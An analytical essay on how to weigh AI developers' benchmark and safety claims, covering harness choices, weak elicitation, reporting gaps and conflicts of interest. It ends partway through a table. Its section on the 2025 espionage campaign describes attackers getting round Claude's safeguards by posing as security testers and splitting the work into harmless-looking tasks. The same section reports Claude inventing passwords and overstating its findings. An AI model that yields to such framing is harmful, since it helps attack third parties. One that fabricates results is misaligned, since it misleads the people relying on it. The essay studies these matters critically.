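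A private variant's score misleads customers even more if they can't get that variant. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, Meta admitted in April 2025 that it had promoted scores from a different version from the one available to developers. Forlini reports that Meta denied artificially boosting Llama 4's results, but that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" them. By September 2025, LMArena's policy was to list only generally available models.

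OpenAI announced a FrontierMath score for o3 before releasing the model. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created FrontierMath, later tested the public version and got a lower score. The difference alone doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was false, because a developer can get a higher score by testing another version, allowing more computation or using a different selection of problems. But people who wanted to use o3 needed to know how the public version would perform.

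OpenAI had also funded FrontierMath. Epoch disclosed this only after the o3 announcement, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know about it. Funding doesn't make a score wrong, but readers who knew about it could have asked whether OpenAI had seen the problems in advance.

### The software around the model

A model takes a test inside a harness, the software that sends it the problems, gives it tools and controls what it can remember. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that the harness can affect a score more than how much the model reasons.

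ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how efficiently it uses its moves compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's memory features to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

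The foundation tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The games came from a set that the foundation doesn't publish.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
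| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort, and the higher-scoring run cost less.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already argued against the official harness. It explained that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again and again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

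This is a good argument even though OpenAI benefits from it, because the company uses the same settings in its products. ARC Prize now publishes both the 99.9% and the Standard score. The 99.9% is more relevant to someone who plans to use Astra with those settings, but comparing models from different developers requires the Standard score, because the conditions are the same for each.

OpenAI's launch table misleads because it mixes results from two harnesses. It lists Astra at 99.9% and Sol at 7.8%, a gap of 92 points. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that its own harness changes two settings for Astra, but not that Sol's score comes from the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, the gap is 55 points. If the two settings also tripled Sol's score on the unpublished games, Sol would score about 23%, and the gap with those settings on would be about 77 points. Astra is much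 better than Sol either way, but by less than the table suggests.

The mismatched comparison spread widely. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's launch coverage had repeated it without mentioning the harness. The article also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3 with a harness Nvidia built. In OpenAI's table, Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

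OpenAI's choice among the six effort levels made much less difference. The draft it sent to journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published 99.9% matches the result at high effort. OpenAI states under its tables that scores are the highest "at any effort", so it may have been applying this rule. Even so, reporting the best of six runs raised the score by 1.3 points over the draft.

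### How reported scores compare with independent ones

Developers could use all these choices to inflate their scores, but one comparison suggests that the leading ones haven't inflated them by much on GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, Epoch AI took the best-performing model it had tested and compared its own result with the reported score.

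| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
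| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the eight differences is statistically significant, but each test is weak on its own. The standard error is 2.7 points, so a difference has to exceed about 5.3 points to count as significant. A developer that gained 4 points by publishing the best of ten runs would go undetected about two times in three.

Averaging the differences gives a stronger test. Six of the eight reported scores are higher than Epoch's, and the mean difference is +0.7 points. The standard error of the mean is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, divided by eight, or about 1.0. The 95% interval runs from about −1.2 to +2.5 points. It is very unlikely that all eight scores are inflated by 4 points, but an inflation of 1 or 2 points would fit the data.

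Mistral hadn't reported a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Without that figure, the mean difference rises to +1.1 points, and its standard error is still about 1.0. The remaining seven differences vary less than Epoch's standard errors imply, probably because everyone used the same questions. If the standard error of the mean is calculated from that spread instead, it is only about 0.4, which suggests a small upward bias. But seven results is a small sample, and developers may also score slightly higher because they know how to prompt their own models.

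Epoch warns that its findings may not apply to other benchmarks. Outsiders can repeat the GPQA Diamond test, so a developer that exaggerated its score would risk being caught. That reassurance doesn't extend to internal tests or to comparisons between models that used different harnesses.

### When a low score is welcome

The incentive can reverse when a test measures a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer arguing that its model is safe to release benefits from a low score. It can get one without falsifying anything, by making little effort to draw out the model's best performance. This effort, which evaluators call elicitation, includes giving the model suitable tools, allowing several attempts and fixing trivial problems such as wrongly formatted answers.

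A test that makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities can still show that the model has a capability, because the model must have it to succeed. Failure is harder to interpret, since a user with more patience or better tools might get the model to succeed. OpenAI acknowledged this in its o3 system card, describing evaluation results as a lower bound on what the model might be able to do.

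The main critique of developers' elicitation, Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), compared results on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, but METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had already obtained 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's own test of its next model, Sonnet 3.7, gave 0.24. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was thus ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found a similar pattern in 2024, when elicitation made much more difference than the model version on certain tasks.

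Stein-Perlman also described how Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Since people who use a model can often try again, the higher figure is closer to what the model can do in practice.

These examples show that the effect can be large, but not how common it is. Stein-Perlman called them cherry-picked and explained that developers published too little for a systematic analysis. Anthropic had warned that its RE-Bench scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but hadn't said why.

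His second criticism, which applies even to a test with good elicitation, was that developers seldom explained which result would have changed their minds. OpenAI said its models didn't do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous. One of its systems, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what percentage would count as dangerous.

The argument about biological weapons has since changed. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accept that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and points out that the companies must therefore prevent misuse and keep criminals from stealing the models. Weak elicitation can no longer support the claim that such a model is harmless. It could still make the remaining risk look smaller, or help a developer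 argue that a less powerful model needs no special safeguards.

The Astra launch is a more recent example of how much a setting can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal test of exploiting recent software vulnerabilities appeared as 5.5% and later as 11.5%. OpenAI told Forlini that it was considering a return to the lower figure because the higher one came from a level of reasoning that it doesn't sell. The 5.5% score is the relevant one for a customer comparing products, but 11.5% better indicates what Sol could do if an attacker stole it, and even that may be too low.

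A company sometimes wants a high score on such tests. OpenAI advertised Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, another test of exploiting vulnerabilities, as an achievement because the same skill helps customers find and repair weaknesses. To judge which way a score may be biased, a reader should check whether the company is using it to sell the model or to argue that the risk is low.

### What reports leave out

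Readers can allow for these choices only if the developer describes them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, 2025) checked how well the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro did this for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. These reports were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. The researchers used STREAM, a checklist they had helped write, which sets out what a report should disclose about such tests. For most tests, two of them judged each item independently, and all three then settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to respond.

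Seven of the 23 criteria were not met by any of the three reports, and each of the other 16 was at least partly met by at least one. No report fully described its elicitation, gave an example question or stated concretely which results would have disproved its conclusions. For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, compared with 11 of 23 for the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the Gemini report.

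The o3 report left out a caveat about its results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for solutions to problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. Readers would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later tested both models with the harder format it recommends, in which the model has to identify every correct answer. Here o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had apparently hidden an improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI can't have ignored it, but it could have warned readers about the effect of the format.

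The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the other three. Google's figures were accurate, but without the human scores a reader couldn't see that the model performed at an expert's level. The comparison is imperfect for one test because the experts took a harder version.

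Three reports from one season are a small sample, and the researchers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger study for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, covers more kinds of claim. Mahule examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project, and rated the support for each claim on a three-point scale.

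Only 38.1% of the claims were well supported, with a margin of error of about five points, while 20.1% were unsubstantiated and the rest fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. An unsupported claim may still be true, so these percentages don't measure how often developers mislead readers. But a reader who wants to verify a safety claim usually won't find all the evidence needed.

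### What an Evaluation Card asks a report to state

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record to accompany each published score, based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with engineers, evaluators and policy workers. The record should explain what the test is meant to measure, how its creators built and validated it, how the evaluators scored the answers, and what they did to keep test problems out of the training data. It should also state the settings of each run, any changes made along the way, and whether others can obtain the data.

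The card specifies exactly what a score refers to. For example, GPT-5's 99.4% "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Readers can then avoid comparing it with a score from a different part of the test.

An online tool fills in the cards from existing sources and points out four kinds of problem. It checks whether the report gives enough settings for someone to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider ran the test, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. The report should give at least the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the maximum length of an answer. If the model acts over many steps, the report should also give the harness, the evaluation plan and any limits on it.

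Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one of the minimum settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model and test measure. They also compared 180 cases in which both a developer and an outsider reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

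These figures may overstate the problem, because the tool draws on a few collections and a developer may have published the settings elsewhere. Xu and colleagues found many such false gaps when they read model cards alone. A complete card also doesn't guarantee a good test, since the tool checks whether the information is reported, not how rigorous the test was.

Readers can seldom compare scores from different sources. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party, either the developer or an outsider, had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. These results are much less reassuring than Epoch's GPQA comparison, but Epoch controlled its own test conditions, and many of the differences here may come from different settings.

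The card also has a field for a preregistration, a public plan that the evaluators file before running the test. If the plan fixed the model version, the harness, the number of runs and the rule for choosing which score to publish, a reader could tell whether the developer had picked the best result afterwards. None of the 635 benchmarks in the collection linked to such a plan.

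## How a company's financial interests should change a reader's confidence

AI developers gain or lose money depending on what people believe about their models. High scores attract customers and investors, and reassuring safety test results make it easier to release a product. How much this should change a reader's confidence in a claim depends on whether the company would have published the same claim if it had been false. Readers who ignore the financial interest because the company's staff know the model best are therefore mistaken, as are those who reject whatever a company says in its own favour.

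### Reassurances and admissions

Suppose a company states that its new model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, and a reader initially thinks the statement has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, the company will very probably publish it, say with a probability of 0.9. If it is false, the company may still publish it, say with a probability of 0.6, because its tests missed the ability or its managers preferred the more convenient of two results. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so the reader's confidence should rise only from 50% to 60%.

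Suppose the company admits that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's computers. It might have kept quiet about a real attack, so the probability that it would publish this admission if the attack happened is only 0.5. But it seems to have little reason to invent an attack, so the probability that it would publish the admission if nothing happened might be 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 25, which raises a reader's confidence that the attack happened from 50% to 96%.

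The 0.6 in the first case covers honest mistakes, hopeful interpretations and badly chosen tests as well as deliberate falsehoods, so it doesn't imply that the company lies. Fraud requires misleading readers knowingly or recklessly, but a biased author may sincerely believe every word. A reader can therefore give a reassurance little weight without accusing anyone of dishonesty, and a company's reputation for honesty removes only part of the problem.

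A company's financial interest in a claim can make the claim useless as evidence, but it rarely gives a reader reason to believe the opposite. If the company would publish the claim whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a reader who started at 50% stays there. The ratio falls below 1 only if the company is more likely to publish the claim when it is false, which is unusual.

### Whether admitting danger costs a company anything

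The 96% in the second case depends on the assumption that a false admission would harm the company. A statement against interest is a claim that appears to harm whoever makes it. American courts sometimes accept such a statement from a witness who can't attend, reasoning that people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. An AI company that calls its own model dangerous may frighten customers, encourage regulators to act and give evidence to people who later sue it.

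A start-up investor argues in a Financial Express column that expertise doesn't cancel out commercial interest, and that AI companies benefit commercially only when people see their products as safe. If that is right, readers should distrust the companies' reassurances and generally believe their admissions.

In 2021, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology company's inflated claims and turns them into warnings. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea to the writer Cory Doctorow's argument that exaggerated accounts of Meta's power to make people buy things help the company raise money. Critics who warn of that power may therefore help Meta raise money too.

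Vinsel was writing about critics, but others have extended the idea to companies that issue the warnings themselves. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied it to predictions of an AI catastrophe. The argument is that a model that could cause a disaster must be powerful, and customers and investors pay for powerful models. Another version is that large companies may exaggerate danger to obtain regulations that they can afford to follow but smaller competitors can't.

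These arguments should raise a reader's estimate of the probability of a false or exaggerated admission. If that estimate is 0.2 instead of 0.02, the likelihood ratio in the hospital example falls from 25 to 2.5, and the reader's confidence should be 71%. If it is 0.4, the reader's confidence should be only 56%.

An admission can hurt a company with one audience and help it with another. If a company admits that its model helps hackers, a bank may avoid the model, while an investor may take the admission as proof that the model can do difficult work. The reader has to estimate the overall effect of each statement, because it can differ between sentences in the same document.

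### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) set off the best-known dispute of this kind. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the attacks succeeded.

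According to Anthropic, the attackers pretended to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences, and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, and believed this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

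Anthropic didn't name the victims or the hacking tools. It also published no indicators of compromise, the traces of an attack (such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of files) that other organisations can look for on their own networks. BleepingComputer reported in *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) that Anthropic didn't answer its requests for technical information.

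Many security researchers objected to Anthropic's paper. Kevin Beaumont argued that the missing indicators suggested Anthropic didn't want anyone to challenge its account, and that existing defences would probably detect the attackers' openly available tools anyway. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a specialist called djnn, who listed what such reports normally contain and found almost nothing in this one that outsiders could verify. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had included indicators when it described another group's use of AI. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler of Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could.

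Anthropic's account at least partly answers Tentler. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray describes asking Claude Code for a hacking program and being bluntly refused, but he points out that people have used role-play to get round such safeguards since the early days of ChatGPT. The lack of indicators, which Murray also raised, was a more serious problem.

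Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* accepted more of the story. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found several details plausible, including the splitting of tasks and the low success rate, but thought the account probably overstated the AI's autonomy. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90% figure and thought existing software could have achieved similar efficiency.

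### What the 80–90% refers to

Anthropic didn't explain how it calculated the 80–90% figure, and it described the figure in different ways. In the full report, it is a share of "tactical work", and people contributed 10–20% of "total effort". In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic called it a share of the whole campaign and said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions. Its witness at a later congressional hearing called it a share of the campaign's tasks.

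The choice of measure makes a large difference. In one example from the full report, Anthropic says that Claude worked for one to four hours while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. Measured by time, people did between about 1% and 14% of the work in these examples, but they made nearly all of the critical decisions. A conventional password cracker can make thousands of guesses with little human help, so carrying out a high share of the operations isn't proof of much intelligence.

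The shorter post also contained an error that made the attack sound more impressive. Anthropic wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The prompt public correction counts in the company's favour, but the critics would have predicted an error in that direction.

According to The Stack, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, claimed in 2024 that the company's Opus model could identify complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that Opus appeared to have invented both the bug in Clinton's example and the fix.

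### What Anthropic added later

In December 2025, Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath to two congressional subcommittees. The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), includes reasons for blaming China that the original report had left out. Graham cited technical evidence from the network the attackers used to hide their location. He also said that the targets matched known Chinese interests and that the operators kept Chinese working hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays.

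Graham also testified that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with partners, including other leading AI developers. This partly answers the objection, because a company can help defenders without publishing indicators. But the partners' findings would be much stronger evidence than Anthropic's statement that it had shared the data. Graham conceded that the attackers used no fundamentally new techniques.

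Testifying under oath makes a deliberate lie riskier, so the testimony adds some weight. But the same company was describing the same investigation, so the testimony isn't independent confirmation. Politicians repeating the claim doesn't confirm it either. *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), the hearing invitation from the House Committee on Homeland Security's Republican majority, describes the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which is weaker than Anthropic's wording. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner called the operation the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country", although Graham's written testimony described the targets as foreign governments and global companies.

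China's foreign ministry responded that the country doesn't support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. The ministry would have said much the same whether or not the accusation was true, so its denial should barely change a reader's confidence in the accusation.

Anthropic gave more evidence for some later cases. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that all kinds of attackers had taken up the methods of the 2025 campaign. It names the malware of a suspected Russian espionage group, has a section for indicators of compromise and refers to a Microsoft report on one of the same techniques. This evidence makes it more plausible that AI could run much of an attack in 2025, but it doesn't confirm what GTG-1002 did. It also suggests that Anthropic could have published more about the 2025 campaign,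 unless doing so would have exposed a particular victim or detection method.

### How to recognise a costly admission

Each part of the GTG-1002 account could affect Anthropic's business in a different way.

| Claim | How it could hurt Anthropic | How it could help Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers used Claude to break into several organisations | Its safeguards failed | Claude appears capable of skilled work |
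| AI did 80–90% of the tactical work | Customers and regulators may see Claude as dangerous | It advertises Claude's ability to work alone |
| Claude invented passwords and overstated its findings | Customers may see Claude as unreliable | The account seems more candid |
| The Chinese state sponsored the attackers | Little direct harm | It supports export controls that would hold back Chinese rivals |
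| Anthropic detected and stopped the campaign | Detection took up to two weeks | Anthropic appears vigilant |

The first claim deserves the most confidence. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, who could expose a wholly invented attack. That risk makes a false admission unlikely, even if the publicity was useful. The claim that Claude made things up is also credible, because Anthropic sells Claude partly on its reliability and the failure would matter to ordinary customers as well as criminals.

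The 80–90% figure is different because only Anthropic has the complete record, so an exaggeration would be hard to expose, and because a higher share makes both the product and the threat seem more important. Suppose Anthropic would publish the figure with probability 0.5 if it was accurate and 0.25 if the true share was much lower. A reader who started from even odds would then be only 67% confident that the published figure was accurate.

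An admission is more likely to hurt a company if it concerns a failure of the company's own product or staff and doesn't spread the blame across the industry. Graham told Congress that the threat affected all AI models, which may be true but also reduces the damage to Anthropic in particular. An admission does more damage if it contradicts something the company has told customers, leads the company to withdraw a product, or gives injured people grounds for a claim. It does less if outsiders were about to reveal the problem anyway, since the company then gains by describing it first.

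A reader should also look at what the company recommends after admitting a problem. Anthropic advised security teams to experiment with AI for defence, and said the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial to defenders. Graham said the attackers had used an American model because "our technology represents the state-of-the-art", and called for restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The advice may be good, but a company has less to lose by admitting a problem when it profits from the solution it recommends.

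A developer would get hardly any of these benefits from saying that its filter had missed 40% of dangerous requests for three months, that a rival's filter had caught most of them, and that it was refunding the affected customers. It would have little reason to publish that if it weren't true.

### Measured effects of sponsorship

The column in the Financial Express compares AI companies' control over evaluators to that of a drug company that funds a trial, selects the investigators and decides which findings to publish. Medical researchers have measured how much such sponsorship matters. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It combined the results of 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding.

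Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached favourable conclusions, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Provided the products were equally good, about 17 of those 67, or a quarter, would be favourable conclusions that independent researchers would not have reached.

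The sponsored studies may have had more favorable results because companies chose to sponsor trials of their most promising products. The review can't rule this out, since it compared existing studies whose sponsors weren't assigned at random. But the sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less well with their own results than those of other studies did, and better products can't easily explain that.

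Sponsored studies generally weren't worse by the usual standards. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they randomised patients or followed them up, and sponsored studies more often did well at concealing who received which treatment. The bias must therefore come largely from elsewhere, such as comparing a treatment with a weak rival or choosing to publish favourable results. AI developers can make equivalent choices when they select benchmarks and competitors, without falsifying any scores.

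Research on industry ties in AI has mostly counted the ties, and less of it has examined how they change findings. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla studied computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This shows that industry funding was common in that group, but not that funded faculty reached different conclusions.

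Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond is closer to a direct measurement, and it found little if any inflation in developers' scores, so applying the medical ratio of 1.34 to every AI benchmark would be a mistake. The ratio is a better guide to conclusions about risk, which leave more room for judgement and are hard for outsiders to check.

### Why declaring an interest doesn't solve the problem

Authors often deal with a conflict of interest by declaring it, so that readers can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether this works in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students estimated the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, advised them on the value of each one.

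The researchers paid every estimator for accuracy. They paid some advisers when the estimator was accurate and others when the estimate was high, which gave the second group a conflict of interest. Some of the estimators advised by that group learned about the conflict, and their advisers knew they would learn about it.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 |
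| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest made the advice $4.00 higher. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough, so their estimates still rose by $1.33. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate to compensate for the discount they expect, and that they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

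Later experiments limited this finding. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. When advisers had to disclose any conflict, more of them avoided one and their advice was less biased. Disclosure may therefore help when people can give up the interest, as an outside reviewer can by refusing a payment, but an AI company can't give up its interest in its own products.

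Expert readers may also fail to allow for conflicts of interest. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial at a medical journal with about 1,500 manuscripts. Showing some of the peer reviewers the authors' declared conflicts made no significant difference to their ratings.

Readers already know that a company sells the model it describes, so a declaration of financial interests is more useful when it reveals a hidden one, as Epoch's late disclosure of OpenAI's funding for FrontierMath did. Even then, readers should lower their confidence according to what the money could have influenced, rather than assume that the declaration resolved the conflict of interest.

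### Employees' shares

Many of the people who write these documents own part of the company. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning the employee gains full ownership in stages, often over four years. An employee who receives $2 million in shares on a four-year schedule and leaves after one year gives up about $1.5 million.

Even a tiny holding in a company can matter. A funding round in September 2025 valued Anthropic at $183 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Graham cited to the House Committee on Homeland Security. At that value, 0.001% of the company was worth $1.83 million, and an announcement that lowered the company's value by 5% would have cost someone with that stake about $90,000.

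A planned share offering strengthens this interest because staff who could not sell their shares may soon be able to. They gain if good news comes out before they sell and bad news comes out afterwards. The company also faces greater legal risk if it misleads investors, so an offering can make its statements more cautious as well as more favourable. A reader should be most careful with vague claims, because they can raise the share price without containing a definite falsehood that investors could sue over.

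Someone who gives up shares to criticise an employer makes a costly statement. In 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, though he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back vested shares, but he didn't know this when he refused.

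The sacrifice is strong evidence that Kokotajlo meant what he said. It is weaker evidence that he was right about the risks of AI, since a sincere person can be wrong. He also went on to found a forecasting organisation, whose work attracts more attention if people share his concerns. For other departures, the reader should find out what the person gave up. An employee who leaves unvested shares behind loses little if a new employer provides an equally valuable grant.

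### Critics, rivals and vendors

Critics can have financial interests too. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people so that regulators would eliminate open-source models. Meta had released many models that anyone could download, and strict rules on such models would have harmed it. LeCun might well have made the accusation even if Anthropic's account had been accurate, so the accusation alone should hardly change a reader's confidence in that account.

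Part of LeCun's accusation can be checked against Graham's opening statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, in which he urged three immediate steps: government-led testing of models, more sharing of threat information, and better AI tools for defenders. None of these is a ban on open models, although compulsory testing could be harder for small developers to afford. The hearing therefore gives little support to the strongest form of the accusation, but it confirms that Anthropic was using the case to promote policies it favoured.

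Security researchers can gain attention by debunking a famous company, and some sell competing services. These motives don't weaken their main objection to the GTG-1002 report, which is that it contains no indicators of compromise, because anyone can open the report and check. Beaumont's suggestion about why Anthropic omitted the indicators is harder to check, so his credibility matters more there.

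The other witnesses at the hearing also stood to gain from a serious threat. Eddy Zervigon asked Congress to fund a move to encryption that quantum computers can't break, and his company, Quantum XChange, helps federal agencies make that move. Michael Coates, whose investment firm specialises in cybersecurity, recommended autonomous defence systems. Royal Hansen of Google recommended modernising old technology, and Google sells cloud services that replace it. All four witnesses, including Graham, worked for businesses that benefit when people believe the danger is growing, so their agreement that it was growing doesn't amount to four independent confirmations.

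Companies that sell AI evaluations can benefit from both alarming and reassuring results. An alarming result can persuade governments and customers that they need more testing, while a reassuring one may please the developer that will decide whether to hire the evaluator again. A reader should find out who paid for the test and who is likely to pay for the next one. If it is the developer in both cases, the reader should lower their confidence in a favourable finding more than in an unfavourable one.

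## What the authors' expertise adds and how an outsider can judge it

A developer's staff usually know more about its models than any outside evaluator or critic, because they chose the training data, ran the tests and saw the failures. Their knowledge helps a reader only if they report it honestly. A psychology textbook from Macmillan defines a credible source as both expert and trustworthy.

A simple model shows how competence and honesty combine. Suppose a company tests a model for a dangerous ability. If the model has the ability, the tests detect it with probability d, and the company then reports it with probability h. Otherwise the company announces that the model is safe, as it always does when the model really is safe. A dangerous model therefore gets a reassuring report with probability 1 − dh, and the likelihood ratio of the reassurance is

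1 / (1 − dh)

If staff would detect 90% of dangerous abilities (d = 0.9) and report half of those (h = 0.5), the ratio is 1.8. Better tests that raise d to 0.99 increase the ratio only to 2.0, while raising h to 0.9 instead increases it to 5.3. The ratio is 2.3 both for staff who would detect 95% of dangerous abilities and report 60% of those and for outsiders who would detect 60% and report 95%, so the two groups are equally useful to a reader.

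Secrecy makes it hard to find a source who is both well informed and impartial. The people with full access to a system work for its maker and share its interest in the result, while people without that interest have seen less of the evidence.

### How readers react to a source

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, measured how far readers' opinions depend on who they think wrote an article. They gave Yale history students booklets of four articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical nuclear-powered submarine. They printed the same text with a trusted source named at the end for some students and a distrusted source for others. The submarine article was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students considered trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which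 1% did.

The students answered opinion questions five days before reading the articles, immediately afterwards and again four weeks later. The main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions.

| Measure | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Net share of opinions that moved towards the article, immediately | 23.0% | 6.6% |
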